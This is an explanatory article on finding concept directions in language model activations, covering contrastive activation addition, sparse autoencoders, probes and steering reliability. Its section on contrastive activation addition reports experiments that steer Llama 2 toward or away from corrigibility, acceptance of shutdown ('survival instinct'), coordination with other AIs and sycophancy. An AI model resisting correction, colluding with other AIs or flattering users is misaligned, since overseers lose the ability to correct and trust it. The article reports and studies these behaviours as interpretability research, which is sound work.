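# Finding concept directions in language models from arbitrary input pairs instead of curated contrasts

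## How differences between activations reveal concepts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some directions in the space of activations correspond to properties a person would recognise, such as whether the text is in French or has a positive tone. Adding such a direction to the activations while the model writes can change that property in the output. The usual way to find a direction is to write or select pairs of texts that differ only in that property, run the model on them, and subtract one text's activations from the other's. Researchers have more recently studied how much of this effort is necessary, and whether the same directions can be found from unmatched pairs, including pairs picked at random from a dataset.

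### Activations and steering

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions. Researchers call the vector that passes from layer to layer the residual stream. An activation is this vector at one layer and one position, and it typically has a thousand or more entries. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses the usual notation, h with one index for the layer and one for the token position.

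Information flows forward through the text, so the activation at the last token can reflect everything before it, and researchers often use that one activation to represent the whole text. Whatever rule they choose for representing a text, they have to apply it to both texts of a pair. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, the groups of examples, the positions and the normalisation together determine the resulting direction.

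Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In a typical example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scaled a steering vector v to length one and added αv to the residual stream at every token position in layer 40, halfway through the network. The later layers then processed the altered activations as usual. The number α set the strength and sign of the push, and a run with α = 0 served as the control. Steering takes little compute, but its effects are uneven. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes vectors that work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some individual prompts.

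### The linear representation hypothesis

Subtraction would be pointless if a model encoded each concept differently in every text. The assumption that it does not is the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) spells out, an activation is a sum of vectors, one per concept. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, write the same idea as

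z = Ac

where z is the activation, c is a list with one number for each concept in the text, and A is a fixed matrix. Column k of A is the direction of concept k, and the number in c sets how far the activation lies along it.

The idea comes from work on word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if the space had a direction for gender. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common later. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

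Lee and colleagues' survey is fairly critical of the hypothesis that models represent features as directions. Engels and colleagues disproved the strong version, that every feature is a direction, by showing that language models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can reply that any counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to tie each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Two results in the survey show why. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear readout of whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while a readout of "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. In two language models, Merullo and colleagues found linear structure for relations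 whose members often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simplified model that training on next-token prediction favours linear concept directions. Lee and colleagues point out that the argument covers only the last layer. Experiments tend to find the cleanest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation for this mismatch. The equation z = Ac is best read as an approximation that holds well for some concepts at some layers.

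### What subtraction cancels

Suppose a model's activations had only three entries, and texts varied in only three concepts: sentiment (1 for positive, −1 for negative), language (0 for English, 1 for French) and subject (1 for hotels, 0 for anything else). Let the directions be (1, 1, 0) for sentiment, (0, 1, 1) for language and (0, 0, 1) for subject. Four texts then have these activations:

| Text | Sentiment, language, subject | Activation |
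|---|---|---|
| I loved the hotel | 1, 0, 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| I hated the hotel | −1, 0, 1 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| J'ai détesté l'hôtel | −1, 1, 1 | (−1, 0, 2) |
| J'ai détesté le train | −1, 1, 0 | (−1, 0, 1) |

Subtracting the second activation from the first gives (2, 2, 0), which is twice the sentiment direction. Both texts are in English and about a hotel, so the contributions of language and topic cancel. In a simple example of steering, adding (2, 2, 0) to the activation of "I hated the hotel" produces the activation of "I loved the hotel".

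Subtracting the third activation from the first gives (2, 1, −1), which is twice the sentiment direction minus the language direction. The subject cancels again, but two concepts remain, and we can't tell from the three numbers alone that there are two or how to separate them.

If the two texts of a pair have concept lists c and c̃, the difference vector is z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c). Joshi and colleagues call c̃ − c the concept shift. Concepts with the same value in both texts have a zero in the concept shift, so they don't contribute to the difference vector. Subtraction also removes any constant vector that the model adds to all its activations, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out for differences generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*.

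This cancellation helps more in a real model than in the toy example. A language model probably represents far more concepts than its activations have entries, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the concept directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a readout along one also picks up the others. A difference vector involves only the concepts that changed. For example, Joshi and colleagues give the pair "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves at least five concepts, but the shape and the object stay the same, so only three remain to untangle.

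### From matched pairs to random ones

In a curated pair, the two inputs are chosen to differ in only one concept. For gender, Joshi and colleagues use word pairs such as "groom" and "bride" or "grandpa" and "grandma". The inputs in any one pair still differ in other ways (a groom and a bride also wear different clothes), so researchers average the difference vectors over many pairs. Contrastive activation addition, the standard steering method, does this with hand-built prompts.

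A concept direction can also be computed from inputs that are labelled but not matched into pairs. *From Behavior to Mechanism* sorted 100 items by how the model responded, averaged the activations of the items labelled "derail", and subtracted the average of the rest. It used half the items to build the vector and half to test it. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's gives the same result as averaging the differences over every possible pair with one member from each group. Features that appear in both groups cancel only on average, and only if they are spread evenly between the groups. For example, if most of the negative reviews in a collection were in French, the "sentiment" direction would also partly represent language.

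Pairs can also come from collecting two of a model's answers to the same prompt. The shared prompt automatically keeps the topic and usually the language the same, but nothing controls how else the answers differ. Two replies to the same medical question might differ in length, caution and correctness at once.

Random pairs are the least curated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) pairs each sentence in a generated collection with another sampled uniformly from the same collection. The sentences are labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, but the pairing ignores these labels. For example, it could pair "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" with "The question was answered when the family announced the event", which differ in all four concepts.

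Random pairs take almost no work to collect, and nobody has to decide beforehand which concept to look for. Curated pairs require both the labour and the decision, and Joshi and colleagues give the expense as their reason for wanting an alternative. But fewer concepts cancel when random pairs are subtracted, so each difference vector is a mixture of concepts. Averaging the difference vectors no longer helps either, because when both texts are drawn independently from the same dataset, each difference is as likely as its opposite and the average tends to zero. Any method for random pairs therefore has to find components that recur across many mixed differences, and someone still has to work out what those components mean. The experiments on uncurated pairs try to measure how much is lost and gained in moving from curated to random pairs.

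### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Two tools serve as points of comparison throughout this literature, and both work on single activations, without pairs.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Researchers train it on labelled examples, usually by logistic regression, to predict the label. High accuracy shows that the activations encode the label linearly, but not that the model uses this information.

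Yao and colleagues stress that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different objects, although both are lists of the same length. In the toy example, a probe with weights (1, 0, 0) gives the correct sentiment for every text, 1 for the first and −1 for the other three, regardless of language and subject. The sentiment direction, however, is (1, 1, 0). Steering "I hated the hotel" with twice the probe's weights would give (1, −1, 1), which corresponds to a sentiment of 1, a language of −2 and a subject of 3. The sentiment is right, but the other two values are outside their range. The weights and the direction are the same only in special cases, for instance when the concept directions all have length one and are at right angles to each other.

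A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the usual form in two steps:

f = σ(W(z − b)),  ẑ = Df + b

The encoder turns the activation z into a list f of numbers called latents, usually many more than z has entries. The function σ sets most of the latents to zero; in the popular TopK version, it keeps only the k largest. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ẑ from the columns of D, each weighted by its latent. Training adjusts W, D and b to make ẑ as close to z as possible. In versions without a fixed k, a penalty on the total size of the latents keeps most of them at zero. Ideally, each latent tracks one concept, and its column of D is a candidate steering vector. The sparse shift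 autoencoder of Joshi and colleagues applies a similar idea to difference vectors.

### Identifiability and how to score it

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has learned the true concepts, because mixtures of them can reconstruct the activations equally well. For any invertible matrix L, the product Ac equals (AL)(L⁻¹c). In the toy example, an autoencoder that learned one latent for "sentiment plus language" and another for "sentiment minus language" could reconstruct every activation perfectly, but each of its steering vectors would change both concepts.

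A method is identifiable if enough data guarantees that it recovers the true concepts up to their order and scale. It doesn't matter which latent represents a concept such as sentiment, or in what units. A weaker guarantee allows an arbitrary invertible mixture, such as L, of the concepts. Joshi and colleagues show that this is too weak for steering, because each learned vector may change every concept.

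Sparsity is supposed to favour the true scheme over the mixed one, because a text pair that differs only in sentiment would need one active latent under the true scheme and two under the mixed scheme. For ordinary SAEs, there is no general guarantee that this works. Nelson and colleagues studied a weaker requirement, that two training runs on the same data agree up to the order and sign of the latents, and proved that even an SAE with a perfectly stable dictionary D can leave the latent values undetermined. But *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs recover the true features when those features are extremely rare, and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions, including a cap on the number of features per data point, that are sufficient for recovery even when features outnumber dimensions. It is hard to check how closely real activations meet such conditions,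 because the true features are unknown.

When researchers do know the true concepts, as with texts they have generated or labelled, they can measure recovery with the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. They compute the correlation between every concept and every latent across many examples, drop the signs, match concepts to latents, and average the matched values. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. Take two concepts and two latents with these correlations:

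| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Language | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Joshi and colleagues require a one-to-one matching and choose the one with the highest total. Matching sentiment with latent 1 and language with latent 2 gives 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, while the reverse gives 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the MCC is 1.3 / 2 = 0.65. Mueller and colleagues instead let each concept take its best latent, even if another concept has already taken it. Here both concepts take latent 1, and the score rises to (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70. This more lenient rule gives a higher score when one latent mixes two concepts, although such mixing is undesirable in a latent used for steering. Because the rules differ, scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

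## Contrastive activation addition with hand-built pairs

Contrastive activation addition is the standard method for curated pairs, and any method that works with unlabelled or random pairs competes with it. Contrastive activation addition developed from a simpler method that needs only a single pair.

### One pair: activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described a simpler method, activation addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. To make a model's writing more positive, they ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. If the prompts differed in length, they padded the shorter one so that every token position had its own difference vector. They multiplied these vectors by a strength c and added them to the activations of a new prompt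 at the same layer. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered model with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

They ran many of their tests on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was already old in 2023. They built one vector from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt. Adding it at the best layer raised the share of outputs containing a wedding-related word from about 2% to more than 90%. The method had a much smaller effect on toxicity. The average toxicity score of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model fell from 0.134 to 0.112, and its text became less fluent. LLaMA-3's score fell from 0.114 to 0.108.

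With only one pair, nothing averages out the unintended differences. The sentences in another of their pairs, "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", also differ in length, and only the second contains a negation.

### Hundreds of pairs: contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues pointed out in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) that activation addition did not work for every behaviour and was sensitive to the choice of prompts. To address this, they averaged over a dataset of closely matched pairs. (Many later papers cite the first author as Rimsky.)

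Each pair starts from a question with two possible answers, labelled A and B, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or change, one question is whether the model agrees to a change that would make it use more slang. The model consents in answer A but not in answer B. The researchers append "(A)" to one copy of the question and "(B)" to the other, run the model on both, and record the activation at the answer letter. The two inputs are identical up to that letter. By then the model has processed the question and both options, so the activation can represent what choosing A means as well as the letter. When the researchers let the model continue writing after the letter, it typically justified the answer, which suggests that the activation represents the meaning of the choice.

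The steering vector for layer L is the mean of the difference vectors:

v = (1/n) Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

Here n is the number of pairs, a(p, c) is the activation at layer L for question p with answer letter c, c⁺ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and c⁻ is the other letter. To steer the model, the researchers add λv to the layer L activations at every token position after the user's prompt. A positive λ should increase the behaviour and a negative λ should reduce it.

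Panickssery and colleagues tested this on seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They took most of the questions from an evaluation set published by Anthropic and had GPT-4 write the questions for hallucination and refusal. The table gives their results for λ = −1, 0 and 1, in that order. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, measured on 50 new questions. The free-text figures are GPT-4's ratings out of 10 for answers to open questions.

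| Behaviour | Pairs | Multiple choice (13B model) | Free text (7B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 0.20, 0.22, 0.39 | 0.58, 0.26, 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.45, 0.57, 0.83 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.42, 0.54, 0.78 | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 950 | 0.44, 0.49, 0.66 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.28, 0.35, 0.63 | 4.28, 4.75, 5.66 |
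| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.56, 0.63, 0.60 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.56, 0.78, 0.86 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |

Adding the vector raised the multiple-choice probability for six of the seven behaviours, by 0.08 to 0.28. For the seventh, sycophancy, the probability fell slightly whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector. In free text, the vectors for corrigibility and immediate reward had large effects, and the refusal vector had almost none. The name "survival instinct" is misleading here, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to give high ratings to answers that accept being switched off.

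The vectors also added to the effect of ordinary instructions. A system prompt asking for corrigibility raised the probability from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. Side effects were modest at these strengths. On a sample from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Larger multipliers made the text noticeably worse.

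### What averaging removes and what it keeps

The idea behind the format is that only the answer changes within a pair, so everything else should cancel. The equation z = Ac shows that this is only partly right. If sᵢ is the concept shift of pair i, the difference vector of that pair is Asᵢ, and the mean over all n pairs is

v = As̄, with s̄ = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n.

Each concept therefore enters the steering vector in proportion to its average shift. For example, every pair contrasts the answer letters A and B, and Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by letter. If A is the matching answer in half of the pairs, the letter shifts average to zero. If A is the matching answer in 60 of 100 pairs, the steering vector keeps 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the letter direction.

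Adding more pairs reduces only the variation that is independent from pair to pair. This variation shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so four times as many pairs halve it. A shift that goes the same way in most pairs does not shrink. For example, if A were the matching answer in 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, the vector would still keep 0.2 of the letter direction. Likewise, if the corrigible answers in a dataset were consistently more polite than the others, the steering vector would include politeness. Other researchers have since produced this kind of distortion on purpose in controlled experiments.

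The results in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) fit this account. Using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 36 multiple-choice datasets, the researchers computed steering vectors from different random samples of pairs. The vectors varied widely when each sample had 5 to 30 pairs, but their cosine similarity was above 0.99 when each had 200 to 500. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) A few hundred pairs are thus enough to remove nearly all the random variation.

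The same researchers also varied the format of the pairs. Some formats appended the answer letter, as in the original method. Others put an instruction or five worked examples before the question, encouraging the behaviour in one input and discouraging it in the other, and the researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered. Vectors from all seven formats worked about equally well on average. But vectors built from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost at right angles to each other.

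Each vector probably combines the behaviour with whatever else consistently differs in its format. A behaviour may also have several directions, any of which will steer it. In either case, a vector that stays the same from sample to sample is not necessarily the direction of the concept.

### How reliably the vectors work

Steering can fail on individual test questions even when it works on average. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on individual questions from 40 datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. For each question, they took the logit (the model's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability) of the answer that matches the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5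 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The slope is the steerability. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it should increase.

Every dataset contained some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the questions had them. Braun and colleagues later found the same problem in about a third of all their test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Some of the worst datasets in Tan and colleagues' study had two separate clusters of questions, one that the vector steered correctly and one that it steered backwards.

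The answer format is part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter marked the matching answer, and in some datasets also whether that answer was "Yes" or "No", so neither should have affected the vector. Yet steering worked much better for some letters and words than for others. In one corrigibility dataset it worked better when the matching answer was B, and in a dataset about self-awareness when it was A. In some datasets these two factors explained much of the variation between questions. If concepts added up, as in z = Ac, balancing the letters would have cancelled their effect. The bias suggests that the model represents the behaviour and the answer format partly in combination, which balanced pairs cannot correct for.

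How well steering worked depended more on the dataset than on the model. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 tended to be easy in Qwen 1.5 too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors also transferred fairly well to prompts with an added instruction, but less well when the instruction had changed the model's normal behaviour. This is a problem in practice, because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it would not otherwise do.

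Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the model does not represent these behaviours linearly, or that it represents what a person calls one behaviour as several separate ones. In the second case, labels would make the problem worse, because they would group the separate behaviours together and the method would average over them. Tan and colleagues therefore propose looking for the separate behaviours without supervision.

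### Agreement among the difference vectors

Researchers have since found that they can often use the difference vectors alone to predict whether a steering vector will work. The mean of these vectors isn't enough, because vectors can have the same mean whether or not they point in similar directions. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the mean (1, 0), and so do (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), but only the last two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Each of them has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the mean, compared with 0.71 for each of the first two.

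Braun and colleagues found that in datasets with high agreement, steering had larger effects and pushed fewer questions the wrong way. They found the same for a second measure, which they call the discriminability index or d′. To compute it, they project all the activations onto the line through the two group means, one for matching and one for non-matching answers. The index is the distance between the means divided by the typical spread of each group:

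d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(s²₊ + s²₋))

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the group means on this line and s²₊ and s²₋ are the variances. If the means lie at 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.65, d′ is about 3.1.

These results came from a single old model, but they have held up on newer ones. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups. It correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Agreement with the mean did almost as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. The correlations remained strong after the researchers controlled for differences between datasets and between layers.

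Bhattarai and Alhanai also investigated why these measures work. They generated artificial activations from a known target direction plus randomly selected other features, computed the mean difference, and compared it with the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the two matched, and only −0.33 with the number of interfering features. So in this setting, a high ratio is a good sign that the mean difference is close to the true direction.

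That conclusion depends on how they built the data. The interfering features were random and unrelated to an example's group. If the matching answers were always more polite, politeness would shift the same way in every pair. The difference vectors would then agree more closely, but their mean would be further from the intended direction. High agreement therefore shows that the pairs have something in common, which may not be the intended concept.

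Researchers disagree about what low agreement means. Braun concludes in his thesis that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model does not represent along a line. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a good direction often exists, but that researchers miss it because they test every concept at the same layer and strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues computed 500 difference vectors per concept by applying 5 pairs of contrasting prompts to 100 questions. Steering usually worked best at the layers where these vectors agreed most. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement reduced the trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average.

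Robertson and colleagues also describe disagreement between directions that more searching can't fix. For some concepts, the five prompt pairs gave similar directions within each question, but the direction changed from one question to the next, so the average fit the individual questions poorly. Concepts with more of this variation took longer to tune, and their best results were also worse, with a correlation of −0.46. The amount of searching required therefore explains only some of the failures.

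In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five of the original behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, and chose the layer by its d′. In Gemma, steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised the share of answers that preferred immediate reward from 24% to 98%. In Llama, steering at the chosen layer raised the share of hallucinated answers only from 36% to 48%, although another layer reached 80%. Llama's sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy. Across all models and behaviours, trying the three layers with the highest d′ achieved a median of 97% of the best possible improvement, with 15 test runs instead of 110. This also held in free text. The position of the model's activation on the line between the means helped predict whether steering would succeed on a particular input in multiple-choice datasets with a high d′, but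 gave inconsistent results in free text.

Even a clean direction may fail to steer a model that does not use it for its output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how well a concept's representation at a given layer aligns with the model's output vocabulary. Across five models and 24 families of binary concepts, this score had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Steering had no effect where a concept was present in the activations but not aligned with the output. Together with the work on agreement, this means that the pairs must share a direction, and the later layers must use that direction to produce text.

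### AxBench: mean differences against sparse autoencoders

If labels are worth the effort, a mean difference computed from labelled examples should do better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which finds its directions without labels. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a much wider range of concepts than the studies of contrastive activation addition. It took 500 concepts from the descriptions of latents in GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A typical concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. The tests covered two layers each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models.

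Each concept has 144 labelled training examples. Half are responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half are the Gemma model's ordinary responses to other instructions. The mean difference in this benchmark is therefore a difference between two group averages, without matched pairs. Because a different model wrote each group, the argument about consistent shifts implies that every mean difference probably includes some of the contrast between GPT-4o-mini's style and Gemma's. The benchmark does not measure how much this matters.

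Each method had two tasks. In the detection task, it had to recognise new texts that contained the concept. Some texts without the concept were deliberately hard, for example by using a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering task, a language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each method and concept.

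| Method | Use of labelled examples | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | to compute the direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | to train a classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | none | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | to choose the latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 | to train a direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
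| Prompting | none | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Labels improved detection, but much of their value was in choosing a latent. For most concepts, the SAE already contained a latent that detected the concept well, but it was often not the one with the matching description. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, close to that of the mean difference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts, so the lower score partly reflects poor descriptions. The task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

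Labels made less difference to steering. The mean difference scored higher than the SAE, but both scores were low out of a maximum of 2, and it beat the SAE on only 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. Most of the mean difference's advantage came from the earlier of the two layers in each model. Choosing the SAE latent with labelled examples didn't help. The linear probe used the same labels as the mean difference and detected concepts just as well, but its steering score was less than half as high. This fits the distinction between a probe's weights and a steering vector.

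Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which used the same data and had a steering score more than twice that of the mean difference. It trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to produce the example texts when added to the activations. How a method uses the labels therefore matters more for steering than whether it has them. Asking the model for the concept in a prompt still worked best.

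Wu and colleagues tested only two layers per model, so their results may underestimate how well a mean difference can work. Robertson and colleagues cite the benchmark as an example of fixing the layer in advance. But changing the layer could also help the SAEs, so we don't know which method would gain more.

### Later results for SAEs

A later comparison, *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025), found a smaller gap on some tasks. Xie also used Gemma 2 models and GemmaScope, but chose the SAE latents differently. He ran the model on prompts with and without an instruction, or with and without worked examples, and listed the most active latents at the last token of each prompt. He then discarded the latents on both lists, which removed many that were active regardless of the instruction, such as ones for programming terms. He steered with a single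 one of the remaining latents.

On school-level maths problems, the chosen latent led the models to reason step by step and improved their answers more than the mean difference did. Xie made the push strong at the start of the answer and let it fade over the next few tokens, because a constant push often made the model repeat a single word. On a test of instruction following, he reports that the two methods performed about equally overall, but results varied a lot between tasks. When the task required output in the data format JSON, 97.56% of outputs complied with the mean difference, compared with 43.9% with the best latent. When it required writing entirely in lower case, 95.56% complied with the mean difference and 92.22% with the best latent. Each figure comes from a single run.

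The latents' descriptions were a poor guide here as well. Three mentioned JSON, but one of those latents never produced valid JSON. The descriptions of the two latents that worked for lower case had no obvious connection to it. Xie's SAE had learned its directions without labels, but he still needed curated pairs, prompts with and without the instruction, to find the useful latents.

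## How the choice of pairs distorts the direction

Adding more pairs does not remove differences that most of them share. Several research groups have kept the intended concept fixed and varied the examples or the testing method to measure how far such differences can pull a vector away from that concept.

### The imbalance formula

Suppose every text in one group has the target concept and every text in another group lacks it. If activations follow z = Ac, each concept k contributes its direction aₖ to the mean difference, multiplied by the difference between the two group averages of that concept. Call this difference the imbalance, δₖ. With the target counted as 1 in one group and 0 in the other, the mean difference is

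v = μ₊ − μ₋ = aₜ + Σ δₖaₖ

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the group means, aₜ is the target direction, and the sum runs over all the other concepts. For matched pairs, δₖ is the average shift in concept k, so this is the formula v = As̄ with the target written separately.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) steered the network that encodes prompts for an image generator. When they computed an age direction from prompts such as "a young woman" and "an old man", moving along it changed the person's gender as well as their age. If 90% of the old people and 10% of the young people in such a set were men, the imbalance would be 0.8, and the age vector would contain 0.8 of the direction from woman to man. Ekin and Gandelsman then switched to balanced pairs such as "a young person" and "an old person", and averaged only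 the vectors at the words for age. The edits affected gender less, but because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from balancing the pairs.

The formula has no term for variety within the groups, so variety adds only random error. A collection can range from cooking to tax law without distorting the direction, as long as each topic makes up the same share of both groups. Uniform groups can still distort the direction if they differ from each other in something other than the concept. If every text in one group had 50 words and every text in the other had 60, the direction would include a contribution from length.

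The damage also depends on how long the unwanted direction is. If one other concept is out of balance and its direction is at right angles to the target's, the cosine similarity between the vector and the target direction is

cos(v, aₜ) = 1 / √(1 + ρ²), with ρ = δₖ‖aₖ‖ / ‖aₜ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Take a topic whose direction is three times as long as the target's. An imbalance of 0.2 gives ρ = 0.6 and a cosine of 0.86, which is tolerable. An imbalance of 0.9 gives ρ = 2.7 and a cosine of 0.35. Small imbalances can also add up. Ten of them at right angles to one another, each with ρ = 0.3, reduce the cosine to 0.73.

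The distortion is worst when another concept changes together with the target in every pair. That concept's imbalance is 1, and the vector is aₜ + aₖ. Adding more such pairs can't separate the two directions, because every pair contains the same sum. Separating them requires examples in which one concept changes without the other.

Some distortions do no harm. The extra component may not affect the later layers, or the user may not mind the extra change. A distortion is hard to notice when the test examples have the same imbalance as the examples used to build the vector, because it can then raise the score.

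### Topic skew

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately unbalanced the topics in their training data. For ten concepts from AxBench, they sorted the example instructions into five topics by clustering their activations, then built two training sets of the same size. One, which they call balanced, kept the natural proportions of the topics. In the other, about 90% of the examples came from a single topic.

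They computed the vectors by grand-mean centring. This method takes the mean activation for each class of examples (here, one class per concept), averages the class means to get the grand mean μ_G, and subtracts the grand mean from the target's mean:

δ = μₜ − μ_G

Here the vector δ is the target's displacement from the grand mean. With C classes, it equals (1 − 1/C) times the difference between the target's mean and the average of the other class means. Grand-mean centring therefore still gives a difference of means, with all the other classes as the comparison group, and the imbalance formula applies. If every class leaned towards the same topic to the same degree, the topic would cancel.

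The topic component did not cancel in the skewed data. The cosine similarity between the grand-mean vector and the topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of the vector's squared length lay along the topic direction. By the formula, the target's examples must have leaned towards the topic more than the other classes did on average. The table gives AxBench steering scores (from 0 to 2) for this vector and two corrected versions.

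| Method | Natural proportions | 90% one topic | Cosine with the topic, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-mean centring | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Oracle | | 0.583 | 0 by construction |
| Contrastive projection | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The oracle uses the true topic labels to find the unit topic direction u, then removes it from the vector δ by computing δ − u(uᵀδ). It scores 0.583, slightly higher than grand-mean centring did on the natural data. The skewed examples had therefore kept the information about the concept but added a large topic component to it, as the formula predicts, so subtracting that component restored the vector.

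In practice, nobody has topic labels for every possible distortion. The method that Xenos and colleagues propose, contrastive covariance steering, needs only the concept labels. It looks for directions along which the target class spreads out from the grand mean more than the other classes do. For each class c, they compute a matrix S_c such that wᵀS_c w is the mean squared distance of the class's activations from the grand mean along a direction w. They then form

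Aₜ = Sₜ − r × (average of S_c over the other classes)

and keep the k directions with the highest values of wᵀAₜw, which are the leading eigenvectors of Aₜ. The steering vector is the part of δ that lies within those k directions. The number r sets how heavily the method penalises variation in the other classes.

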